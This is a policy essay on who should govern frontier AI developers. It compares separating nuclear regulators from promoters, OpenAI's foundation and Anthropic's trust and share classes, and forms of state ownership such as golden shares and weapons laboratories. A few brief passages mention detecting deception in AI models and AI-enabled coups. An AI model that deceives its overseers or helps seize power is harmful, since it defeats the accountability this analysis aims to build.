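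Splitting the AEC did not protect every neglected duty. An internal study had found the safeguards on explosive nuclear material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to stop terrorists from stealing it and making a bomb. One reason was that the regulatory division gave theft less priority than reactor safety. Both were safety duties, so removing the agency's job of promoting nuclear power would not have settled the conflict between them. The committee responded by giving protection against theft its own bureau, equal in rank to the one for reactors.

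Congress separated the nuclear regulator from the developer but left the developer with both weapons and civilian energy research. The Department of Energy (2025) reports that over two-thirds of its budget in recent years has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including managing the stockpile and cleaning up contaminated sites.

A separate regulator can still care about the industry's finances. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to limit the owner's losses.

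Other agencies with several duties have had disasters too. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* lists the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, the Federal Reserve, and a Japanese nuclear regulator that also promoted nuclear power. These cases make the danger of combining duties plausible, but three famous failures cannot show how often combined agencies fail, or whether separate ones do better. Having a separate regulator did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the NRC opened.

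### Does a safety agency ever approve anything?

The opposing complaint is that the split made the regulator too cautious. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will face an inquiry, but one who refuses a good reactor will probably hear little about it, because the people who would have benefited do not know who they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor would cause 0.1 deaths a year on average and replace a coal plant whose smoke causes 20. A regulator that must consider only the reactor's own safety would count the 0.1 deaths and ignore the 20 that the reactor would prevent.

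Critics blame the NRC for the shortage of new American reactors. They point out that none went from first application to operation under its supervision until 2023, when the first of two new units started at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump complained that the NRC charged applicants by the hour for slow reviews, and he ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

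The timing is a problem for this argument. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including the 1974 orders, which came before the NRC existed, and then ordered no more for decades. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and borrowing became expensive. Construction costs had also started to climb under the AEC, which had a legal duty to encourage the industry. The NRC may well have made matters worse, especially with its new requirements after Three Mile Island, but its single duty can't have started the trend.

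The more recent record is also mixed. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, of which the owners completed only the two at Vogtle. Two others, in South Carolina, had cost about $9 billion when their owners abandoned them in 2017. At Vogtle the licence review took about four years, and the second unit entered service 12 years after that. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The NRC has also renewed the licences of most of the country's older reactors for another 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has no reason to approve anything.

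Critics reasonably answer that the length of a review does not measure the full burden of regulation. Rules also affect a reactor's design and slow changes during construction, and the expense of an application deters some companies from applying. Nobody can count those companies directly. On this evidence, the NRC probably bears part of the blame for cost and delay, but the case that it bears most of the blame is weak.

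The 18-month deadline brings back the multitask problem. Anyone can easily check whether the NRC met the deadline, but not how carefully it did the review. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that the NRC will tend to shift effort from care to speed. Even a regulator with a single statutory purpose has to decide both quickly and correctly, and no reorganisation can assign those tasks to different agencies, because they are part of the same decision. Biber gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which must review new medicines promptly and ensure that they are safe.

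An AI regulator should lean further towards refusal when a mistaken approval could not be reversed. If it wrongly blocks a medical model, it can later change its decision, though patients will have lost some months of benefit and some may have died. But if it wrongly lets a developer publish the weights of a model that can help to make a pathogen, nobody can recall them. A bias towards refusal is therefore easier to defend for a short list of irreversible steps than for AI products in general, where the regulator should have to count the benefits it is delaying.

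### The options and their costs

Separate agencies are the strongest remedy when the duties really conflict. The administrative cost can be modest. The Senate committee put the net cost of creating both successors to the AEC at about $4 million a year. Coordination is a greater burden. Biber says it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because they would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would face the original conflict. A frontier model presents the same problem, since a product regulator might demand a safeguard that the armed forces want removed from the same weights. It makes more sense to separate the power to approve a model from the job of promoting or buying it than to create a regulator for each role. The new agency also has to last. In Wellock and Boyle's history, which ends in the early 1980s, the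 NRC and the Department of Energy survive attempts to dismantle them.

Separate divisions within one body are cheaper than separate bodies and make it easier to share information. A developer can also set them up on its own, by giving its safety staff a different chain of command from its product staff. The AEC's experience from 1961 to 1974 shows the weakness of this arrangement, since both divisions reported to the same leaders, who had more to gain from development. Giving the head of the safety division a fixed term and a protected budget would help, as would requiring written reasons from anyone who overrules the division's advice. Government bodies, including the Super Intelligence Force whose head President Trump named in October 2026, can also be checked for whether the officials who judge a model work for someone whose success depends on it.

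An outside appeal leaves the roles combined but lets another body intervene. Biber describes a range of such arrangements, from an agency that can only comment on another's decision to one that can block it. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about actions that might drive a species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the result. That can protect a goal the main agency would neglect, but litigation is slow and expensive. When the White House budget office reviews regulations, the president can enforce its decisions directly, though this takes up the time of the president and senior staff. For frontier AI, both a developer the regulator has refused and an outsider who objects to an approval should be able to appeal. Any irreversible step would have to wait until the appeal was over, because the appeal could not undo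 it.

The easiest option is to rank the duties in statute. The Federal Aviation Administration must by law encourage both the development of civil aviation and its safety, but the law doesn't say which comes first. Congress was clearer with the National Park Service, which must provide for visitors' enjoyment in ways that leave the parks unimpaired. Biber notes that the Service must still decide how many hotels and roads are too many. An AI statute could similarly put preventing irreversible harm above speed and revenue, but officials would still have to judge how much risk a particular model poses.

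The legislature can keep the power to make a few decisions itself. Since 1964 only Congress has been able to add land to the national wilderness system or remove it, partly because critics doubted that the Forest Service would protect land with valuable timber. Congress has since had to pass dozens of laws to adjust the system. That process is tolerable for forests but would be too slow for decisions on individual AI models. The legislature could still reserve the power to change how an agency's duties are ranked, so that an agency under pressure to approve a model could not quietly reorder them.

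## Choosing an owner: private companies bound by a charter

Frontier AI developers in the United States have so far had private owners, and two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tried to bind themselves to a public purpose. Both are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Such a charter is meant to make directors consider that purpose before they approve a training run or a release, when damages and fines are a distant threat.

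### The case for private ownership

Adam Thierer argues against public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which rival companies try ideas and the bad ones fail. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and Thierer expects politics to drive those choices. He would rather deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulation. His argument against ownership is good for most AI products but weaker for existential risks, which leave no chance to learn from failure.

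Private ownership also disperses power if there are several developers. No president has exclusive access to the best models, and a company can refuse an official order that the head of a state laboratory would have to obey or resign over.

Private companies can also raise large sums from investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record sale. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and six technology companies invested another $26 billion privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A legislature would have had to raise that money through taxes or borrowing. Investors paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had set, although the shares gave them almost no control. A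 public purpose evidently need not deter investors, although this may be because they do not expect it to cost them much.

### OpenAI: a foundation in control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The foundation's control comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes these rights as the power to appoint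 every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time.

Accounts differ on whether only the foundation can dismiss a director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation alone can appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, agrees that only the foundation can appoint them but calls its right to dismiss them "non-exclusive". If shareholders also have that right, they could dismiss a director who blocks a profitable release even if the foundation objected, although the foundation would choose the replacement.

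Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained two safety commitments before she let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions, which is stricter than the usual duty to balance those interests against others. The foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. California's attorney general, Bonta, said he had secured commitments that OpenAI would prioritise safety, use charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in the state.

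These are real powers, but the two boards were almost identical when the restructuring took effect, as Transformer notes, and Altman sat on both. Directors who serve on both boards are unlikely to use the foundation to overrule decisions they have just made at the company. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government, to its board and safety committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he at least can judge its decisions without having voted for them.

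The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. If halting a release cut the company's October 2025 value by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion. Its directors would not lose money personally, but they would have less to give away. The foundation's resources grow with the company, which OpenAI presents as an advantage. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the same link is a reason not to pay a supervisor in the company's shares.

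### Anthropic: a trust and five classes of share

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation does not alone make directors accountable to the public. It created the trust in 2023 to provide that accountability. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

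By October 2026 the trust had filled four of its five places. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the members as the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; a national security specialist; a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

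Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
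| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders normally choose the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or elect others who would.

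That majority can disappear through neglect. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was still empty in early October, after Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. So the trust lacked a working majority for more than four months, though it could have filled the seat itself. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, criticized similar delays in replacing two trustees and filling another board seat. A charter could avoid this by naming a deputy for each seat.

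Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to oversee nominations and governance. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The founders' extra votes are the first that Anthropic's leaders have had, according to The Information's August 2026 report *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calculates that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders' share lapses once there have been fewer than three of them left for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot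 replace them all at once.

The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want faster returns. But it makes a coup by the company's leaders harder to prevent, because four colleagues can outvote every other shareholder.

It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might have no real power if stockholders could overrule it easily, and that outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Anthropic still had not published it in early October 2026, when loops asked for it. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus later that month, concludes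 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people inside the company now hold a power that the 2023 account attributed to stockholders.

### Who can go to court

Both companies are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes properly. The shareholders must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. These cases usually go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide them without a jury. People harmed by an AI disaster cannot sue on this ground, because directors owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from the company's public purpose. Even shareholders who qualify will usually lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and struck a balance that a person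 of sound judgement could accept.

Anthropic's listing made it far easier for shareholders to meet the threshold for suing. They now needed only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% holding would have cost $22 billion. A pension fund worried about safety could bring a case, and so could a hedge fund that thought the board had spent too much on safety, because the board's duty is to balance safety against shareholders' returns. OpenAI was unlisted when it restructured, so a shareholder there needed a 2% holding, worth about $10 billion.

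Anthropic's trustees answer to an even narrower group. According to the 2023 account, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the clear right to sue them would belong to the company and these stockholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain.

OpenAI has a stronger outside enforcer because a charity controls it. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to state court if the foundation abandoned its purpose. But they are also elected politicians with many other duties. California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face does not require proof that the foundation betrayed its mission.

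Donors can also try to hold a company to its charter in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of and donor to OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October, before any trial. A court will find a new structure much harder to undo once investors have put billions of dollars into it.

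### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of its six members made the decision, and they needed no investor's consent. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and received almost no warning. But it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

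The board gave way because its legal right to run OpenAI would have been worth little without the company's employees, even though no court had overruled it and no shareholder had outvoted it.

It is less clear how far the dispute was about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety. The board also explained its decision badly, and staff might have reacted differently if it had told them specifically what had gone wrong. Before dismissing a chief executive, a board needs a successor who is ready to start and reasons it can publish the same day.

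### The restructuring, and July 2026

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the for-profit business in exchange for shares. Former employees, legal scholars and others in the Not For Private Gain coalition asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Nonprofit control was the central feature of the charter, and it would probably have ended without officials who had authority over the charity.

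Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) still calls the outcome a major loss for the public, though it credits the restructuring with leaving the nonprofit responsible for safety. OpenAI had previously capped investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit, and the restructuring removed that cap. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the new arrangement has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That may be true, but most of OpenAI's rivals have no controlling charity, so the comparison may not be very reassuring.

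The coalition regards July 2026, nine months after the restructuring, as the most significant test of the new structure. The break-in at Hugging Face that month exposed a gap in the undertaking to Delaware. The strongest measure it names is halting a release, which could not have stopped tests of an unreleased prototype. The safety committee's remit covers development, so it could have insisted on safer tests, but only if it knew about the earlier warnings. A charter should give such a committee the same power over training and internal tests as over releases, and let staff bring alerts to it directly.

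### Do investors and staff always win?

Critics conclude from events at OpenAI in 2023 that a charter stops constraining a company once enough money is at stake. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a reason not to assume that the real distribution of power in an AI company matches its governing documents.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its investors have much weaker voting rights than usual. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so even spreading the shares among investors worldwide would not change who decides. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

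That answers the point about investors' votes, but not the one about staff. OpenAI's employees and chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave, and on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust simply by voting. A fair defence of this arrangement is that four or five people who choose their own successors can make terrible mistakes, and someone has to be able to correct them. But most of the people correcting them would own shares. It would be safer to require the consent of somebody who owns none, or at least a published explanation and a delay before the change takes effect.

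Investors also have influence through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With roughly $79.4 billion from the share sale and the $26 billion from technology companies, it would have about $237 billion, just over a quarter of those commitments. Only $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, so Anthropic could afford a pause of some months. A pause of several years would require its suppliers to renegotiate or new investors to provide money, regardless of who elected the directors.

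On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Eleven days later, he said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would slow down the whole industry.

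Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but said that Anthropic had to be judged by its actions. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also weakened its pledge to pause development.

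The six-week delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but it is weak evidence about the trust because Amodei already wanted to go more slowly. Better evidence would be a case where the trust's directors stopped something he and the other founders wanted to do. A charter could make such cases visible by requiring the trustees to report each time they overrule management or are overruled. It could also require the company to give a public official a contractual right to enforce its purpose in court, so that enforcement does not depend on shareholders.

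## Choosing an owner: the state, in whole or in part

A charter relies mostly on a developer's own shareholders, founders and staff to enforce the company's purpose. A government can instead become an owner to get a share of the profits, a say in dangerous decisions, or both.

| Form | What the state controls | What the state earns | Closest American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Very little, since the board still decides | Its share of dividends and gains | Intel, 2025 |
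| Golden share | A veto over named decisions | Nothing | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Voting stake | Votes and board seats in proportion to its shares | Its share of dividends and gains | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, 2026 |
| State-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The site, the budget and the programme of work | Nothing, and it pays the contractor a fee | Los Alamos, since 1943 |
| Full nationalisation | Everything, including who works there | All profits and losses | Airport security screening, since 2001 |

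### Stakes, offers and a bill

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the government may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, describes the stake as passive, with no board seats. He gives the price as $11.1 billion, which includes grants Intel had already received. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such federal stakes have often replaced subsidies that were meant to come without ownership.

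When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government took no equity but obtained a golden share with a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use the veto. The episode suggests that a golden share can work without a formal vote. It also shows that the holder will use it for whatever purpose its veto powers allow, in this case protecting jobs.

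OpenAI offered the government a stake before the government had asked for one. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, cites a Financial Times report on a plan for each leading American AI company to put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. As reported, the plan would share the companies' wealth but not control over them. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. In mid-September, an interviewer was still asking a Pentagon official whether the government should own any part of these companies.

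Anthropic took a different approach in October, pledging 5% of its shares to a benefit fund of its own, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That would give the state no interest in Anthropic's share price, but Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the fund.

Sanders wants control as well as money. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI receipts, to be paid in new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, so its existing owners would keep half the company. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate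 would confirm them. The commission would also appoint directors in proportion to the government's stake, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

Those directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even when that hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. OpenAI's similar commitment to Delaware covers only safety and security questions. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one without other shareholders' support. American Action Forum reads the tax as applying to every class of share. If that includes shares with no financial value, the commission would get a share identical to the one Anthropic's trust uses to elect most of the board, and the two holders could deadlock.

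The bill would make the commission responsible for much more than existential risk. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives the commission five goals, without ranking them: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It reserves one of the seven seats for an expert in AI safety. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could resist decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. If the commission used its influence to protect jobs, it might have little left for a dispute about a training run.

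Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It might also fail in court. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that the government would be seizing private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids, even if it calls the seizure a tax.

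### A saving of ten and a harm of thirty

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out the standard argument about when the state should own a service. Its main example is prisons. A contract can specify how many inmates a private prison must hold but not everything that matters about how guards treat them, and the prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

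The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory that works for the government. Suppose its private owner can save 10 by shortening its safety tests, which does an expected 30 of harm to the public. The contract requires tests, but nobody can define a good test precisely enough for a court to enforce. The owner keeps the 10 and bears none of the 30, so it makes the cut and society loses 20. The salaried manager of a public laboratory would need the government's permission to make the cut and would not keep the saving, so the manager has little reason to propose it. A government that weighs the harm against the saving would refuse.

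If the government discovered the private owner's plan in time, it could pay the owner to drop it. The owner would want at least 10 and the government would pay up to 30, so an even split of the gain would set the price at 20. The owner would then earn twice as much from abandoning the dangerous saving as from making it. The published model is milder than this example because it assumes that a saving is never smaller than the harm it does. In that model, the private owner's fault is putting too much effort into savings that are barely worth having.

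The result reverses when improvements matter more than hidden harm. Suppose a better way of detecting deception in models would be worth 40 to the public but require effort worth 15 from its inventor. A private owner who invents it can refuse to install it until the government pays. If the two split the value evenly, the owner receives 20, for a profit of 5. A public manager has less bargaining power, because the government owns the laboratory and could use part of the idea without the manager. If the manager can bargain over only half the value, an even split yields 10. That is less than the 15 of effort, so the manager doesn't develop the method and the net gain of 25 is lost.

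Private ownership also does better in the model when contracts or competition can prevent the harm, and when a government would fill a public body with its political supporters. Public ownership does better when officials award contracts corruptly. Frontier AI combines serious hidden harms with a great need for invention, so the model does not imply that one owner should control all of it. It implies that the case for state ownership is strongest for the steps where hidden cost-cutting would do most damage and invention matters least, such as guarding an AI system's weights.

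Airport security is a rough test of the theory. Before 2001, American airlines hired private firms to screen passengers, and the firms paid so badly that annual staff turnover exceeded 100% at many large airports. Congress brought in federal employees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But in 2015, according to a leaked government finding, undercover investigators got banned items past the federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Public ownership had removed one reason for poor screening, but it had not made the quality of screening much easier to judge.

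The model also assumes that the government cares about the 30, but a government racing a foreign rival might want the shorter tests more than any private owner does.

### When the regulator holds shares

Senator Angus King sees a "built-in conflict of interest" in government stakes in companies (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). He asks whether a government would pass a regulation that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned. With AI, the same conflict can arise over the release of individual models. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI was therefore offering shares to the same government that was deciding how widely it could sell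 its next product.

Suppose holding back a model would cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 10%. A government with no shares would lose nothing directly. With a 5% stake it would lose about $4.3 billion, and with a 50% stake about $42.6 billion. Approving the release would avoid that loss immediately, while any harm from the model might never happen, or might happen under another president.

Governments already share in companies' success through taxes, though. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so a profitable OpenAI would pay the Treasury far more in tax than a 5% shareholder could receive in dividends. A 5% stake therefore adds less to the conflict of interest than critics imply. But OpenAI was still making large losses in 2026, so it has little profit to tax for now, whereas the market prices a listed share every day. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July, which made the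 government's $8.9 billion stake worth more than $40 billion on paper. An official who restricted Intel's exports could now reduce the value of the government's most visible successful investment.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would extend the conflict to voters by paying them a dividend. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes an annual payment of 5% of the fund, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If the commission stopped a training run and the fund lost a third of its value, the payment would eventually fall below $700. The fund could not sell its shares, so the commissioners could not pay anyone until the companies became profitable and paid dividends of their own. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

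Owning part of every developer might have one safety benefit, because the state would have less reason to hurry any of them. If OpenAI delayed a model and $50 billion of its value moved to Anthropic, an investor who owned half of OpenAI alone would lose $25 billion, but one who owned half of both companies would lose nothing overall. American Action Forum objects to such common ownership because it weakens competition, and notes that the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct. A joint pause might well break that rule, so the safety benefit would require an exemption for safety measures.

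Thierer objects that companies will court officials instead of customers. In R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, he predicts cronyism and regulatory capture. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Huddleston and DeHaven add that a president could press companies to serve political ends and describe the pressure as looking after the public's investment. Even a small stake could create these dangers, because the government can already reward and punish developers through contracts and export controls, and a stake would give it another reason to do so.

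A golden share avoids the financial conflict, since its holder earns nothing from a release. A version for AI could let the holder veto the publication of a model's weights, a sale to foreign owners, and any training run without agreed safeguards. The president should not hold it, because Forethought counts heads of state among those most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup. A department that buys the models should not hold it either. A law could give a regulator the same veto over every developer without creating any shares, but a company can agree to a golden share before such a law exists.

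### The weapons laboratories

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The government owns the three laboratories, but contractors employ the scientists and manage the daily work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, decides what the laboratories work on and how much they spend. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. Since 2018, a partnership of two university systems and the research organisation Battelle has run it.

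The directors still have some independence. Each year they assess the safety and reliability of the weapons, and the law requires the secretaries of energy and defence to pass those assessments to the president unaltered. The director of Los Alamos stopped most work at its plutonium facility in June 2013 over weak precautions against an accidental chain reaction, and the facility took years to recover. A state AI laboratory could easily copy the rule about unaltered reports.

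The contractors face much weaker liability than an ordinary company does. Under a 1957 law the government covers its contractors' liability to the public for nuclear accidents, even when they are at fault. Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, had the same form of ownership as the laboratories. Neighbours sued over plutonium contamination, and in 2016 the two companies that had run the factory settled for $375 million, which they expected the government to reimburse.

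Suing the government directly can be harder still. In 1984 a federal judge found it liable for cancers among people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from suits over its policy decisions. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990. So people harmed by a state laboratory may have to rely on the legislature that funded the work to compensate them.

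Public ownership did not remove the conflict between output and safety either. The FBI raided Rocky Flats in June 1989, and its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The Department of Energy had been paying contractors bonuses that depended heavily on production. In the month of the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51% of the bonus depend on performance on the environment, safety and health. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort implies that the earlier formula would lead contractors to favor production over safety.

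Secrecy hid some of the worst conduct. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the nuclear programme injected 18 patients with plutonium, most of them without informed consent. In an April 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, so security was not the only reason for secrecy. In 1949 the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, and people living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. A presidential advisory committee published a full account of the experiments only in 1995.

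These events are old, and environmental law now applies to the weapons sites in a way it did not then. Still, outsiders like those who examined OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face could not examine AI work in a secret state laboratory unless the law gave some of them security clearance and a right to enter.

A state can own more than one laboratory. The US government founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and the two have checked each other's nuclear weapons work ever since.

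### One project or several

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected the arrangement to resemble defence contracting or a joint venture more than outright seizure.

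Aschenbrenner argues that private laboratories cannot keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence without the state's help. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could rival the government, whereas an official would answer to courts, Congress and a chain of command. He also argues that a secure lead over China would give a government project months to spend on safety before the most dangerous step.

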